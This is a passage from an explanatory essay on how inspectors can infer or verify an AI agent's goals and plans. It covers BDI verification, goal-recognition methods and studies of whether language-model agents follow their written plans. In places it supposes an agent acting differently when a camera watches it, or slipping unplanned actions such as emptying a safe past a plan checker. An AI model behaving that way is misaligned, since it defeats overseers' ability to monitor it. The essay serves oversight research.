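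The study measured trust, confidence and how well people felt they understood, but not whether an explanation helps anyone spot an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Its results don't necessarily count against explanations, because an inspector wants to be right about the system rather than to trust it.

### What the guarantees assume

All these methods treat the program as the whole decision-maker. In the satellite, however, a separate control system makes the fast, low-level choices, and another component turns sensor readings into beliefs. Dennis and colleagues left both out of the check. Even if a proof shows that the program never intends to do something, the control system could still do it.

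The methods also don't check whether the program's symbols match the world. Dennis and colleagues openly acknowledge that they prove the agent always *believes* that nothing bad is happening, not that nothing bad ever happens. One of their search robots looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. They proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has been to every square. To conclude that it will find the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still.

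The assumption about the motors matters because the robot's program adds the belief that it is at a square just before it commands the move there. If the wheels were jammed, the robot would still come to believe that it had searched the whole grid, and the proof about its beliefs would still be correct.

### When part of the agent is learned

Many recent agents have parts trained by machine learning. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers on machine learning in BDI agents. It includes agents that nobody had called BDI if their parts matched those of a BDI agent. Of these papers, 81 deal with representing beliefs or with planning, and 50 use language models. Few deal with generating desires or resolving conflicts between beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini suggest this is because those steps need formal checks, and black-box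 models are hard to verify or patch.

How much an inspector can still check depends on what the learned part does. If it only supplies beliefs, as when a neural network recognises objects and the program picks plans based on them, the model checker can treat the network like any other sensor and try every output it could give. A proof that the agent never adopts a certain goal while it has a certain belief is still valid. But the agent's beliefs become a less reliable guide to the world, because networks make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence.

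A learned component may also help choose between written plans. In one system from the survey, a decision tree suggests actions by adding beliefs to an agent written in Jason, and the agent decides whether to follow the suggestion or its expert-written rules. A checker can branch on every possible suggestion, and summary information already covers all the plans for a goal. Both can therefore still establish properties that hold whichever plan is chosen, but not those that depend on choosing well. An explanation can still give the goals above an action, but the only reason it can offer for choosing one plan over another may be a network's output.

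If the learned part changes the plans themselves, earlier proofs may no longer apply. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Gwendolen agent that learns new descriptions of its actions when the old ones stop working, for instance because a rover's wheels have worn down. A planner then patches the agent's plans, and AJPF verifies the result before the agent uses it. The paper notes that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms, so the check would cover only what the learner had already produced. The patched plan also relies on the learned action description, and a correct proof about the plan wouldn't reveal an error in that description.

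These checks require plans and beliefs in a form that a checker can read. In some of the agents that Agiollo and Omicini survey, a language model holds the beliefs implicitly in its parameters and also writes the plan. Such an agent has no belief base or plan library to run a checker on, even though one can still label its parts "beliefs" and "intentions".

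## Inferring the hierarchy from behaviour

An inspector who has no plan library to read can still try to infer an agent's goal from some of its actions, which is called *goal recognition*. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines the observer's inputs as a description of the actions, the initial state, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions, which is in the right order but may have gaps. The program that infers the goal, the *recogniser*, returns a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each.

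In the locked room, the candidate goals might be leaving and tidying. Both can start with fetching the key, so an observer who has seen only fetch-key can't be certain of either. But the evidence favours tidying, because the robot has to fetch the key to hang it up, whereas it could have left by the window without it.

### Libraries, planners and landmarks

One approach is to match the observed actions against a library of known plans. If the library consists of HTN methods, this is much like parsing a sentence. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, give an example in which a task $T_1$ consists of $T_2$ followed by either $T_3$ or $T_4$:

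$$T_1 \to T_2\,T_3 \mid T_2\,T_4 \qquad T_2 \to a_1 a_2 \qquad T_3 \to a_3 \qquad T_4 \to a_4 a_5$$

An observer who sees $a_1, a_2, a_4, a_5$ can infer the hierarchy from the bottom up. The first two actions make up $T_2$, the last two make up $T_4$, and $T_2$ and $T_4$ together make up $T_1$. This gives the observer a whole tree, with a name for every subtask. But the names come from the library, and the observer has to assume that the agent uses the same library.

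Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) moved away from handwritten libraries, on which most earlier work had relied, and used a planner to generate plans for each candidate goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, added probabilities. For each goal $G$, a planner finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations $O$ and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The more a goal would have cost the agent in extra effort, the less likely it is:

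$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(G,\,O)}}{e^{-\beta c(G,\,O)} + e^{-\beta c(G,\,\neg O)}}$$

Here $c(G, O)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that fits, $c(G, \neg O)$ is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer cheap plans. With $\beta = 1$ and one unit of cost per action, the locked room gives:

| Seen so far | Candidate goal | Cheapest plan that fits | Cheapest plan that doesn't | $P(O \mid G)$ |
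|---|---|---|---|---|
| fetch-key | outside | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| fetch-key | key-on-hook | 2 | none | 1 |
| fetch-key, unlock-door | outside | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| fetch-key, unlock-door | key-on-hook | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |

If both goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot's goal is to leave is 0.27/1.27 = 0.21 after the first action and 0.5 after the second. It is no higher than 0.5 because, although unlocking the door doesn't help with tidying, using the door is also a one-step detour for a robot that wants to leave and could have climbed through the window. If the observer knows the window is nailed shut, the probability after the second action rises to 0.79.

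Counting landmarks, which every plan for a goal must include, is much faster. Gusmão and colleagues describe a version in which the landmarks are actions rather than facts, and a goal's score is the fraction of its landmarks that the observer has seen. With the window nailed shut, leaving has three landmarks (fetch-key, unlock-door, walk-out) and hanging up the key has two (fetch-key, hang-key). After fetch-key the scores are 1/3 and 1/2, and after unlock-door they are 2/3 and 1/2, so the best guess switches from hanging up the key to leaving. With the window working, no single action occurs in every plan for getting outside, so that goal has no landmarks to count.

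### Putting probabilities on a task network

These planners work with goal states. *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, by Höller, Behnke and colleagues, uses a hierarchy instead, to model behaviour more expressively. It adds a new top task with one method for each candidate goal, and changes the actions so that any finished plan must contain the observations in order. The recognised goal is the one whose method the planner picks for the top task. After fetch-key, both "leave" and "tidy" fit, and a planner that looks for short plans would return "tidy". After unlock-door, only "leave" fits, because no method for tidying contains that action.

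A recogniser of this kind gives a single answer with no indication of how close the alternatives were. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, replace it with a probability for each goal. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')},$$

where $P(g)$ is the prior, meaning how likely the goal was before the observer saw anything. To get $P(o \mid g)$, they describe how a goal could have led to the observations, in three stages:

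1. *Decomposition.* The agent splits each compound task $X$ by choosing a method $m$ with probability
$$P(m \mid X) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\beta c(m')}},$$
where $c(m)$ is the method's cost, for instance its number of subtasks. The probability of a whole decomposition is the product over all the choices.
2. *Ordering.* If several actions are ready at the same time, the agent picks one at random, each with the same probability.
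3. *Observation.* The agent has carried out some number of steps, which the observer may not know, and the observer has seen all or some of them.

Take $\beta = 1$, let the cost be the number of subtasks, and suppose that the observer knows the robot has taken exactly one step. By-door has three subtasks and by-window has two, so a robot that is leaving uses the door with probability $e^{-3}/(e^{-3} + e^{-2}) = 0.27$. A robot that is tidying has only one method. All the methods fix the order of their steps, so the second stage contributes a factor of 1 throughout. The observer then sees fetch-key, which has probability 0.27 under "leave" and 1 under "tidy". With equal priors,

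$$P(\text{leave} \mid \text{fetch-key}) = \frac{0.27}{1.27} = 0.21, \qquad P(\text{tidy} \mid \text{fetch-key}) = 0.79.$$

These happen to match the numbers from the planner without a hierarchy. The two approaches differ at the next action, when the robot unlocks the door. With the hierarchy, "tidy" drops to zero, because the library's only method for tidying never involves the door.

If the observer doesn't know how many steps the robot has taken, shorter plans become slightly more probable. Suppose every stopping point is equally likely, including one before the first action. A three-step plan has four such points and a two-step plan has three, so the probability of seeing only fetch-key is 0.27/4 under "leave" and 1/3 under "tidy". The probability of "leave" falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

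The exact calculation adds up the probabilities of every decomposition and every order, which is impossible for large libraries. It also divides by the total probability of the decompositions that can run. If the window is nailed shut, for example, by-window never works, so every successful plan for leaving starts with the key. The observer should then give each goal a probability of 0.5 after the first action.

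Zhang and colleagues approximate each of the two sums by its largest term, which takes two planner calls per goal. For leaving, the most probable plan that fits is the door (0.27) and the most probable plan overall is the window (0.73). Their ratio is 0.37, so the answer for "leave" is 0.27 instead of 0.21. Another source of error is that existing planners return the lowest-cost plan, which isn't always the most probable one. A short plan can be improbable if the agent reaches it only through many choices with many options each.

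Unlike Höller and colleagues' recogniser, the approximation accounts for whether the robot had a better way to reach each goal. Suppose tidying took four steps rather than two. A search for the shortest plan that contains fetch-key would then return "leave", since the door route takes three. But the robot had a better way to leave and no better way to tidy, so Zhang and colleagues' framework would still rank "tidy" above "leave".

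### Dinner guests and spilt milk

The main test is a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts, which combine into more than 1,000 possible meals. The recogniser has to identify the meal from the first part of the cooking. It collects up to five candidate meals, then computes the probability of each.

| Share of actions seen | Höller and colleagues: correct | Zhang and colleagues: first choice correct | Zhang and colleagues: true meal in first three |
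|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| 60% | 80.9% | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 91.5% | 80.3% | 96.3% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the last column, but it compares three guesses from their method with one from the older method. On first choices alone, their method is better while evidence is scarce and worse from 60% onwards. They attribute this to the cooking sequences used as test data, which came from planners that minimise cost and so suit a recogniser that looks for low-cost plans. When they replaced their method's three stages with a simple formula based on plan cost, the first choices were almost exactly as good as the older method's.

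With a fifth of the actions hidden at random, the new method's first choice was ahead only at the 20% mark, by 4.9% to 4.0%. On a second benchmark, called Monroe, the true goal was among its first three in 65% of cases after a tenth of the plan, compared with 30% for the older method. Both reached 100% by the time they had seen 30%. (They left out the Monroe problems that took the older method more than 500 seconds.)

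Real agents also do things that serve no goal on the list. In one kitchen problem, Höller and colleagues' recogniser correctly identified that the cook was making spaghetti carbonara. The researchers then inserted one stray action. When the cook added milk to another container, the recogniser returned two goals, carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the cook instead added spaghetti to a third container, it found no explanation.

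Zhang and colleagues propose task insertion as a remedy, which lets a plan include actions that no method lists. They show that, with a planner that fully supports insertion, a goal keeps a nonzero probability as long as at least one plan for it could contain the observations. They also show that each stray action then makes the observations less likely. They had no such planner, so they couldn't test this version.

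Working through their formulas by hand for the locked room suggests a difficulty. If unlock-door may be a stray action, the observations fetch-key and unlock-door have probability 0.5 under "tidy", because at the second step the model picks at random between hang-key and the stray action. Under "leave", the two-plan approximation still gives 0.37. The recogniser would therefore assign probability 0.58 to tidying and 0.42 to leaving, although the robot has just unlocked the door. The formulas lower a goal's probability to account for when a stray action occurs, but not for the assumption that one occurred at all. Any practical version would need to add that second reduction.

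### The list of candidate goals

All these methods select from a list of possible goals that somebody has written. Writing such a list is reasonable when the agent is a cook or a pedestrian. But people inspecting a trained system are often most worried about a goal that nobody thought of, and a recogniser will divide all its probability among the listed goals, however badly they fit the observed behaviour.

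A longer list of candidate goals isn't a complete answer, because an observer can make a goal fit better by adding whatever the agent happened to bring about. If the robot has left by the door, Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives its actions a probability of 0.27 under the goal "outside" but 0.73 under "outside, with the door open", for which the best alternative plan takes four steps. Only priors that make elaborate goals less likely from the start can prevent this, and the observations don't determine how much less likely those goals should be.

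Language models could in principle suggest candidate goals from their general knowledge. Gusmão and colleagues tested four models on an easier task, choosing from a list of candidates they were given. The models also received the action descriptions, the initial state and the observed actions. The problems came from four standard planning domains and had about 14 candidates each on average. An answer counted as correct if the model ranked the true goal first, even if it tied with others.

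| Recogniser | Correct with 10% of actions | Correct with all actions | Goals returned with 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 98.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% | 0.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weights model, looks better than landmark counting at the start, partly because it named almost five goals at a time. After adjusting for this, landmark counting had higher precision with a tenth of the actions (39% against 28%), but GPT-OSS had higher precision with all of them (94% against 89%). GPT-4o was no more accurate with the complete plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior knowledge of such problems and failed to combine the observations.

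The test may understate what such models can do. The prompt required scores first and an explanation afterwards, so a model that doesn't reason before it answers had to score the problem without working it out. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens per problem, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 produced only about 900 to 1,250. Qwen produced even more than GPT-OSS but often returned nothing usable, so length alone doesn't help. The prompt also didn't mention that the observations might have gaps. Some models noticed that an action's preconditions didn't hold and declared the whole sequence impossible.

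### What the agent believes

A recogniser that plans on the agent's behalf needs to know what the agent's actions do. Ramírez and Geffner also assume that the observer and the agent have complete information about the starting point. If the robot believes, rightly or wrongly, that the window is nailed shut, and the observer doesn't know the robot believes this, the observer will count the trip to the table as evidence against leaving.

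Observers could try to infer the beliefs too. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a neural network around the belief-desire-intention scheme and tested it on simulated pedestrians. The simulation has 24 possible destinations in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences. All the destinations are open, but a pedestrian may believe that up to five are closed.

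The network receives ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian, five recent ones and part of the current path. It first predicts the pedestrian's preferences and which places the pedestrian believes are open. A change in habits is the main clue to a false belief, since someone who used to visit a café every day but has stopped may think it has closed. The last part of the network then predicts the destination from these two predictions and the current path, without direct access to the earlier trips.

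On complete paths, the network's top guess was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a network that saw only the current path. Both did somewhat better before the final tenth of the path, because they average over all the steps, which dilutes the last ones. A closer match, with the same inputs and the same training on beliefs and preferences but a last part that reads the earlier trips directly, scored 47.9%. In a separate set of training runs, however, the closer match scored higher, 25.3% to 19.6%, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the main result suggests.

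The network also had much more difficulty inferring beliefs than desires. Removing the part that predicts beliefs changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. It correctly classified 76% of the places as believed open or closed, but answering "open" every time would score about 86%. On the places that pedestrians believed closed, its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected, was 0.33 out of 1. The network can detect some of these beliefs, but an inspector couldn't rely on it for any particular one.

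Because the beliefs and desires are separate parts of the network, Doering and colleagues could edit one and see how the predicted destination changed. Halfway along a path, they replaced the inferred preferences with preferences for a single other category. The probability of destinations in that category rose by 0.34 on average. Marking the true destination as "believed closed" lowered its probability by only 0.015, or 0.024 for pedestrians who were new to the network. When they treated each pedestrian as one data point, only the drop for new pedestrians was clearly distinguishable from chance.

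They also made the same edits inside the simulator and let the simulator choose a new destination. The network's top prediction matched that choice in 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the conditions, and its top five included it in 33 to 47%. So the edits usually push the network's prediction in a sensible direction, but the new prediction doesn't reliably match what the pedestrian would do.

Training the network required the true beliefs and preferences of every simulated pedestrian. Nobody has such labels for a trained system, and as the paper acknowledges, success with labels doesn't show that anyone could identify beliefs from behaviour alone. The experiment also shows roughly how much a correct model of the agent's movements helps. A Bayesian recogniser programmed with the fact that the pedestrians take nearly shortest paths identified 93.1% of destinations from complete paths. Halfway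 along the paths, when many destinations were still possible, it identified 34.8%, slightly less than the network's 36.3%.

### Habits and detours

The locked-room calculation assumes that the robot prefers short methods, and $\beta$ is the strength of that preference. With $\beta = 0$ the robot ignores length, and the probability that its goal is to leave, given that it did fetch-key, is 0.33. With $\beta = 3$ the probability is 0.05. For a robot that runs policy A and always uses the door, the correct probability is 0.5, since it fetches the key first whichever goal it has. Even $\beta = 0$ gives too low a probability, because it assumes the robot chooses methods at random, when this robot uses the door out of habit.

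In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) learn an agent's habits from examples. They describe a person who can reach the grocery by two equally long routes and always takes the one that goes north through the park. If this person sets off to the east, a recogniser that assumes only efficiency can't tell whether the destination is the grocery or the office, but someone who knows the habit would say the office.

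GRAIL trains one policy for each candidate goal to imitate an agent pursuing that goal. It then compares the new actions with those each policy would have taken and picks the goal whose policy has the smallest average squared difference. In a grid version of the park example, with 20 to 40% of the path visible, GRAIL reached an F1 score of 1.0. A recogniser that had learned efficient behaviour for each goal through reinforcement learning scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

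In another test, the agent made pointless turns before each step. With six candidate goals and 30% of the path visible, the simplest version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the reinforcement-based recogniser scored 0.57. But when the agent took the shortest path and there were only two candidate goals, the reinforcement-based recogniser did slightly better than GRAIL, and it had a perfect score with 30% of the path visible.

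GRAIL needs several correctly labelled examples of the agent pursuing each goal. An inspector could get them by giving a trained system known tasks and recording its behaviour. This works only if the system actually pursues the tasks it is given, and the method can't produce examples of a goal that nobody knows to ask for.

Past behaviour can also supply the priors. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) extends landmark counting to estimate priors from repeated encounters with the same agents. If the robot's goal has been to leave nine times out of ten, the probability that it is leaving this time, given fetch-key, rises from 0.21 to 0.71.

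A detour may also be due to a rule. Oren and Meneguzzi use plan recognition to work out what agents are forbidden to do. Their program identifies the agent's task, generates every other plan that would have achieved it, and lists whatever appears in those plans but not in the agent's own as possibly forbidden. It then removes anything that an agent later does. For instance, travellers who could change planes in London but never do may be subject to a rule against it. A robot that always passes up the window might also be obeying a rule, and an observer who didn't consider this could wrongly conclude that it likes keys. The basic version assumes that the agents never break their rules.

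Goal recognisers usually assume that the agent doesn't know about the observer, or at least doesn't act differently because of it. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) keeps this assumption but lets the observer choose where to look. In its example, a monitor on the way to both destinations is almost useless, while one on the way to only one destination is informative even if nobody passes it. By the same reasoning, an observer with a single camera in the locked room should point it at the hook rather than the table. But a robot that acts differently when watched may leave the hook alone until the camera is gone.

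### A layer that leaves no trace

Suppose now that all the assumptions hold. The observer knows the candidate goals, the actions and the robot's habits, and has watched it for as long as necessary. Compare two libraries for the door route:

| Library | Rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | leave → fetch-key, unlock-door, walk-out |
| 2 | leave → open-up, walk-out; open-up → fetch-key, unlock-door |

Library 2 has an extra layer, a subtask called *open-up*. This subtask has only one method, so we can turn any tree from library 2 into a tree from library 1 by replacing open-up with its two actions. We can also go the other way by grouping the two actions under open-up. Neither change affects the actions or their order, so the two libraries produce exactly the same action sequences from every initial state, and we can't tell which one the robot uses however long we watch it.

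Changing the room also doesn't show which library the robot has. Even when the door is already open, a robot with either library still goes to the table for the key.

An observer can't tell the two libraries apart by counting how often the robot leaves by the door, unless the observer knows the robot's costs and $\beta$ independently. If cost is the number of subtasks, by-door costs 3 in the first library and 2 in the second. With $\beta = 1$, a leaving robot would then use the door 27% of the time with library 1 and 50% of the time with library 2. But a robot with library 1 and $\beta = 0$ would also use the door 50% of the time.

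The same arithmetic can mislead an observer who rewrites library 1 as library 2 only to tidy the notation. The rewrite raises the probability of "leave" after fetch-key from 0.21 to 0.33, although nothing about the robot has changed. Counting the actions that a method eventually leads to, instead of its immediate subtasks, avoids this.

The number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of actions. Three actions in a fixed order allow three: no grouping, the first two together ("get the door open, then go") or the last two together ("get the key, then use it"). Ten actions allow 103,049. If the robot also fetches the key and unlocks the door as part of other tasks, an observer can shorten the description by defining those two actions once as open-up and reusing it. The shorter description is a good reason to include open-up, but only weak evidence that the robot has anything like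 it.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the 4th ICAPS Workshop on Hierarchical Planning (HPlan 2021)* points out that planners often don't output the compound tasks, since an agent only needs to execute the actions. It adds that a program with the full hierarchy can check a plan against the library in polynomial time, even where the check is otherwise NP-hard. The intermediate layers would therefore save an inspector a lot of work, but an inspector can't recover them from the actions alone.

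Preconditions are easier to recover. However we group the actions, fetch-key makes has-key true and unlock-door requires it to be true. With the table of actions and a record of the run, the inspector can therefore list what each step made possible without knowing how the robot divides up its work. To find out whether the robot treats opening the door as a separate task, the inspector needs evidence other than the robot's actions, such as a plan it wrote or the activations that produced the actions.

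## Do language model agents follow the plans they write?

In a language model agent, a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out (a click, a command, an edit to a file) and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Before acting, the model often writes a plan without being asked for one, and it may also write a task list or some reasoning. This text can look like a ready-made means-end hierarchy.

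Suppose an agent in the locked room writes: get the key, unlock the door, walk out. An inspector can treat this as the agent's hierarchy only if four things are true:

- *The agent carries out the plan.* It might climb out of the window instead.
- *The plan is complete.* The agent might empty a safe on the way, or want the key for something else.
- *The steps are valid means.* The key might fit only the cupboard.
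- *The plan influences the actions.* The agent might have a habit like policy A, which takes the same three steps whatever the plan says.

In an explicit BDI program, the interpreter executes the plans themselves, so they necessarily influence the actions, whereas a language model's plan is only additional input text, which the agent may not follow.

### Does the agent carry out the plan?

In September 2026, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents choose one of four planning patterns for each task and write a plan to match:

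- *Predefined:* write the whole plan at the start and don't revise it.
- *Sequential:* carry out one step at a time and revise the rest as results come in.
- *Hierarchical:* split the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- *Search:* write several competing plans, try each one and keep the best result.

The agent then worked in a loop called ReAct, repeatedly writing a thought, taking one action and reading the result. It could see its plan but was not required to follow it. The tasks were household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), errands on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes in real software (SWE-bench Verified).

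A rule-based checker dropped any plan steps that didn't call for an action and matched the rest to what the agent did. It counted a plan as followed if every remaining step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions in between, and its actions didn't have to succeed.

| Pattern the agent declared | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 31–49% | 51–70% | 21–23% |
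| Predefined | too few plans | 26–29% | 28–30% |
| Hierarchical | 1–5% | 15–23% | 15% |
| Search | too few plans | 1% | too few plans |

The ranges cover up to three models (DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4). The table leaves out any model that declared a pattern fewer than 15 times in a run. Across all patterns, agents followed their plans in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on SWE-bench and 42–68% on WebArena.

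Hierarchical plans did badly partly because they were long, and one missed step is enough to fail. But length doesn't seem to explain everything. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49% of its sequential plans, which had 4.3 steps on average. If it had been as reliable on each step of its hierarchical plans, which had ten, it would have followed about 19% of them. It actually followed 0.8%. (Gemma may have chosen hierarchical plans for harder tasks, and every run had a limit of 24 actions.)

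An agent is sometimes right to depart from its plan, as when it plans to take a tomato from the fridge but finds it on the countertop. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71, for a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the rates are rough.

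A task tree, as in HTN planning, is better than a flat list of steps for checking whether an agent followed its plan. One agent planned to acquire a pepper shaker (go to the countertop, take the shaker) and then put it in a drawer (go to the drawer, open it, put the shaker in). If an agent with this plan took the shaker from a shelf instead, it would depart from the lowest level of the tree but still complete the subtask "acquire the pepper shaker". Marking departures on the tree distinguishes this agent from one that never got the shaker, while a checker that requires every step would fail both.

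Developers can also enforce the plan by using a program that sends the steps to the model in order. Oota and colleagues wrote one such program for each pattern. DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% with the search program, partly because that program allows several attempts. But agents may still not finish the plan. With the hierarchical program, they completed the whole plan in 30–41% of ALFWorld tasks and under 2% of Mind2Web tasks.

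### Does the plan cover everything the agent does?

Because the checker ignores extra actions, an agent that emptied a safe between two planned steps could still get full marks. HTN planning with task insertion has the same weakness.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) counted phases that weren't in the plan, across 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent with four different models. The plan came from the standard instructions rather than from the agent, and it was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. One score divides the number of phases in the plan by the number of different phases that appear in the plan or the run, so an agent that adds one new phase to a four-phase plan scores 4/5.

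Two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, often ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. This was useful, but other unplanned steps look more like habit. When the researchers removed "reproduce the bug" from the plan, Devstral-small kept doing it and scored about 0.55 on this measure. When they moved the reproduction phase to after the patch, it still reproduced the bug first. An inspector who had only the plan would have wrongly predicted what this agent would do.

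An inspector looking for such extras in a long session needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that extracts a session's messages, commands and results from its log by fixed rules. A second AI agent then groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and links them by relations such as "uses", "produces" and "checked by". "Uses" and "produces" are close to causal links.

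Kim and colleagues point out that everything built on the extracted records is interpretation. If the graph contains a phase called "validate", the second agent put it there. The agent that did the work may not have divided it that way, as with the subtask *open-up* in the locked room.

### Would the steps work?

Oota and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of each plan from 0 to 3. On ALFWorld, these ratings barely predicted whether the agent would succeed, with correlations no higher than 0.18. Running a plan through an exact description of the actions is a more reliable check.

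*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) did this with 50 tasks in five domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Each task has a hidden model in PDDL, a standard planning language that lists preconditions and effects much like the locked-room table. The agents saw only a prose version of the rules.

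In the *offline* regime, the system had to return a complete plan or declare the goal unachievable. In the *online* regime, it acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 78% | 40% |
| Attempts at solvable tasks that broke a precondition | 46–64% | 66–68% |
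| Unachievable goals recognised | 22 of 240 | 10 of 120 |

The ranges cover different prompting methods and agent designs, with the results for each pooled over four models. Offline, 89% of the failed plans failed because an action's preconditions were not met. Much less often, every action was possible but the plan missed the goal.

The researchers prove that agents should do at least as well online, because they can look up the task, work out a whole plan and then carry it out. The drop from 78% to 40% therefore comes from how the agents behaved. The agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure.

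The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. They chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods in the study were designed for such models. All four are now far behind the best models, so these rates aren't a guide to current agents, but the same test would work on any agent.

Preconditions suit this check because they show exactly where a plan breaks and which fact is missing. If the agent in the locked room plans to unlock the door and walk out, the plan fails at its first step because has-key is missing. But the agent may still have meant to get out by unlocking the door. Like the woman who mixed tonic with petrol, it may have had a false belief, in this case that it already had the key.

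A valid plan can also contain unnecessary steps. Of the successful offline plans, 83% were as short as possible, and the rest either included such steps or took a longer route. Causal links can identify the unnecessary steps. Outside a benchmark, there is usually no complete table of actions to check a plan against.

### What happens to the steps when a goal is hopeless?

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one delivery task, for example, the destination city had no truck. The agents recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 were on a single task in which neither gripper could pick up a ball. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. Online, when agents failed to recognise an impossible task, about nine in ten attempts ended with an action whose preconditions weren't met.

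Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare this with Cohen and Levesque's rule that an agent drops an intention once it believes the goal is unachievable. But the agents may never have formed that belief. A single-minded BDI agent that wrongly thinks there is a truck will also keep trying to deliver the package. To test the commitment rather than the belief, an inspector could convince the agent that the goal is impossible and then check whether it keeps trying.

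Commitment rules can also help find orphaned steps, because an agent should drop a subgoal when it drops the parent goal. When an agent revises its plan, the inspector can list the steps that served only the abandoned goal and check whether the agent still performs them. Suppose the agent writes that it will leave by the window after all, and then goes to the table for the key. Either it had another use for the key that the plan didn't mention, or it is carrying out a step that no longer has a purpose. Neither of the two studies of declared plans measured how often agents perform orphaned steps.

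### Does the plan influence the actions?

An agent can follow a plan without being guided by it. When Liu and colleagues gave their agents no plan, Devstral-small still went through the standard phases in most runs. A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and the drop was large for DeepSeek-R1, although it had followed the plan less closely than the others.

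A more direct test is to change what the model wrote and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) does this with checklists and similar intermediate steps rather than agents' plans. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false and then gives a score. The rubric determines the score exactly from these marks, so if the researchers flip one, they know what the new score should be.

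They compared how often a model's answer fitted its own intermediate steps with how often it fitted both those steps and the edited version. In three of the four tasks, the second rate was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower. The largest gap was for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to trace a short program line by line and predict its output. Its answers fitted its own traces in 74% of cases, but fitted both its own and the edited traces in only 16%.

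Somov and colleagues suggest that a strong model can work out the output from the program without the trace. (They had switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning.) A model that ignores an edited trace may be right to do so, since many edits introduced errors. But if someone edits a plan to stop an agent from doing something, the agent may do it anyway. The model largely stopped ignoring edits when it had to pass its checklist to a separate program that calculated the answer.

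Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for the plan's influence in the model's activations. They asked an agent on ALFWorld to write a plan before its second action. They then replayed the same session to the model with and without the exchange containing the plan, and measured the distance between the two sets of activations just before each action (0 means they point in the same direction). With Llama-3.1-70B, the distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller exploratory set of longer sessions with Qwen3, however, the distance grew, to about 0.13.

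The drop in Llama doesn't show that the model forgot the plan. After the first action, both versions of the session contain thoughts that the agent wrote with the plan in view, and these may repeat parts of it. The two versions also differ in length. Mehta and Datta's other test suggests that agents need much more than the plan. Llama completed 57% of tasks with its full history, 22% with only the system prompt and the four latest messages, and 21% when the plan was added back to those.

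These results suggest that an inspector should test whether the particular agent follows its written plan. In the locked room, the inspector could replace "get the key, unlock the door" with "open the window" before the agent acts. If the agent still goes to the table, the written plan didn't cause it to go there.

### When the plan leaves out the aim

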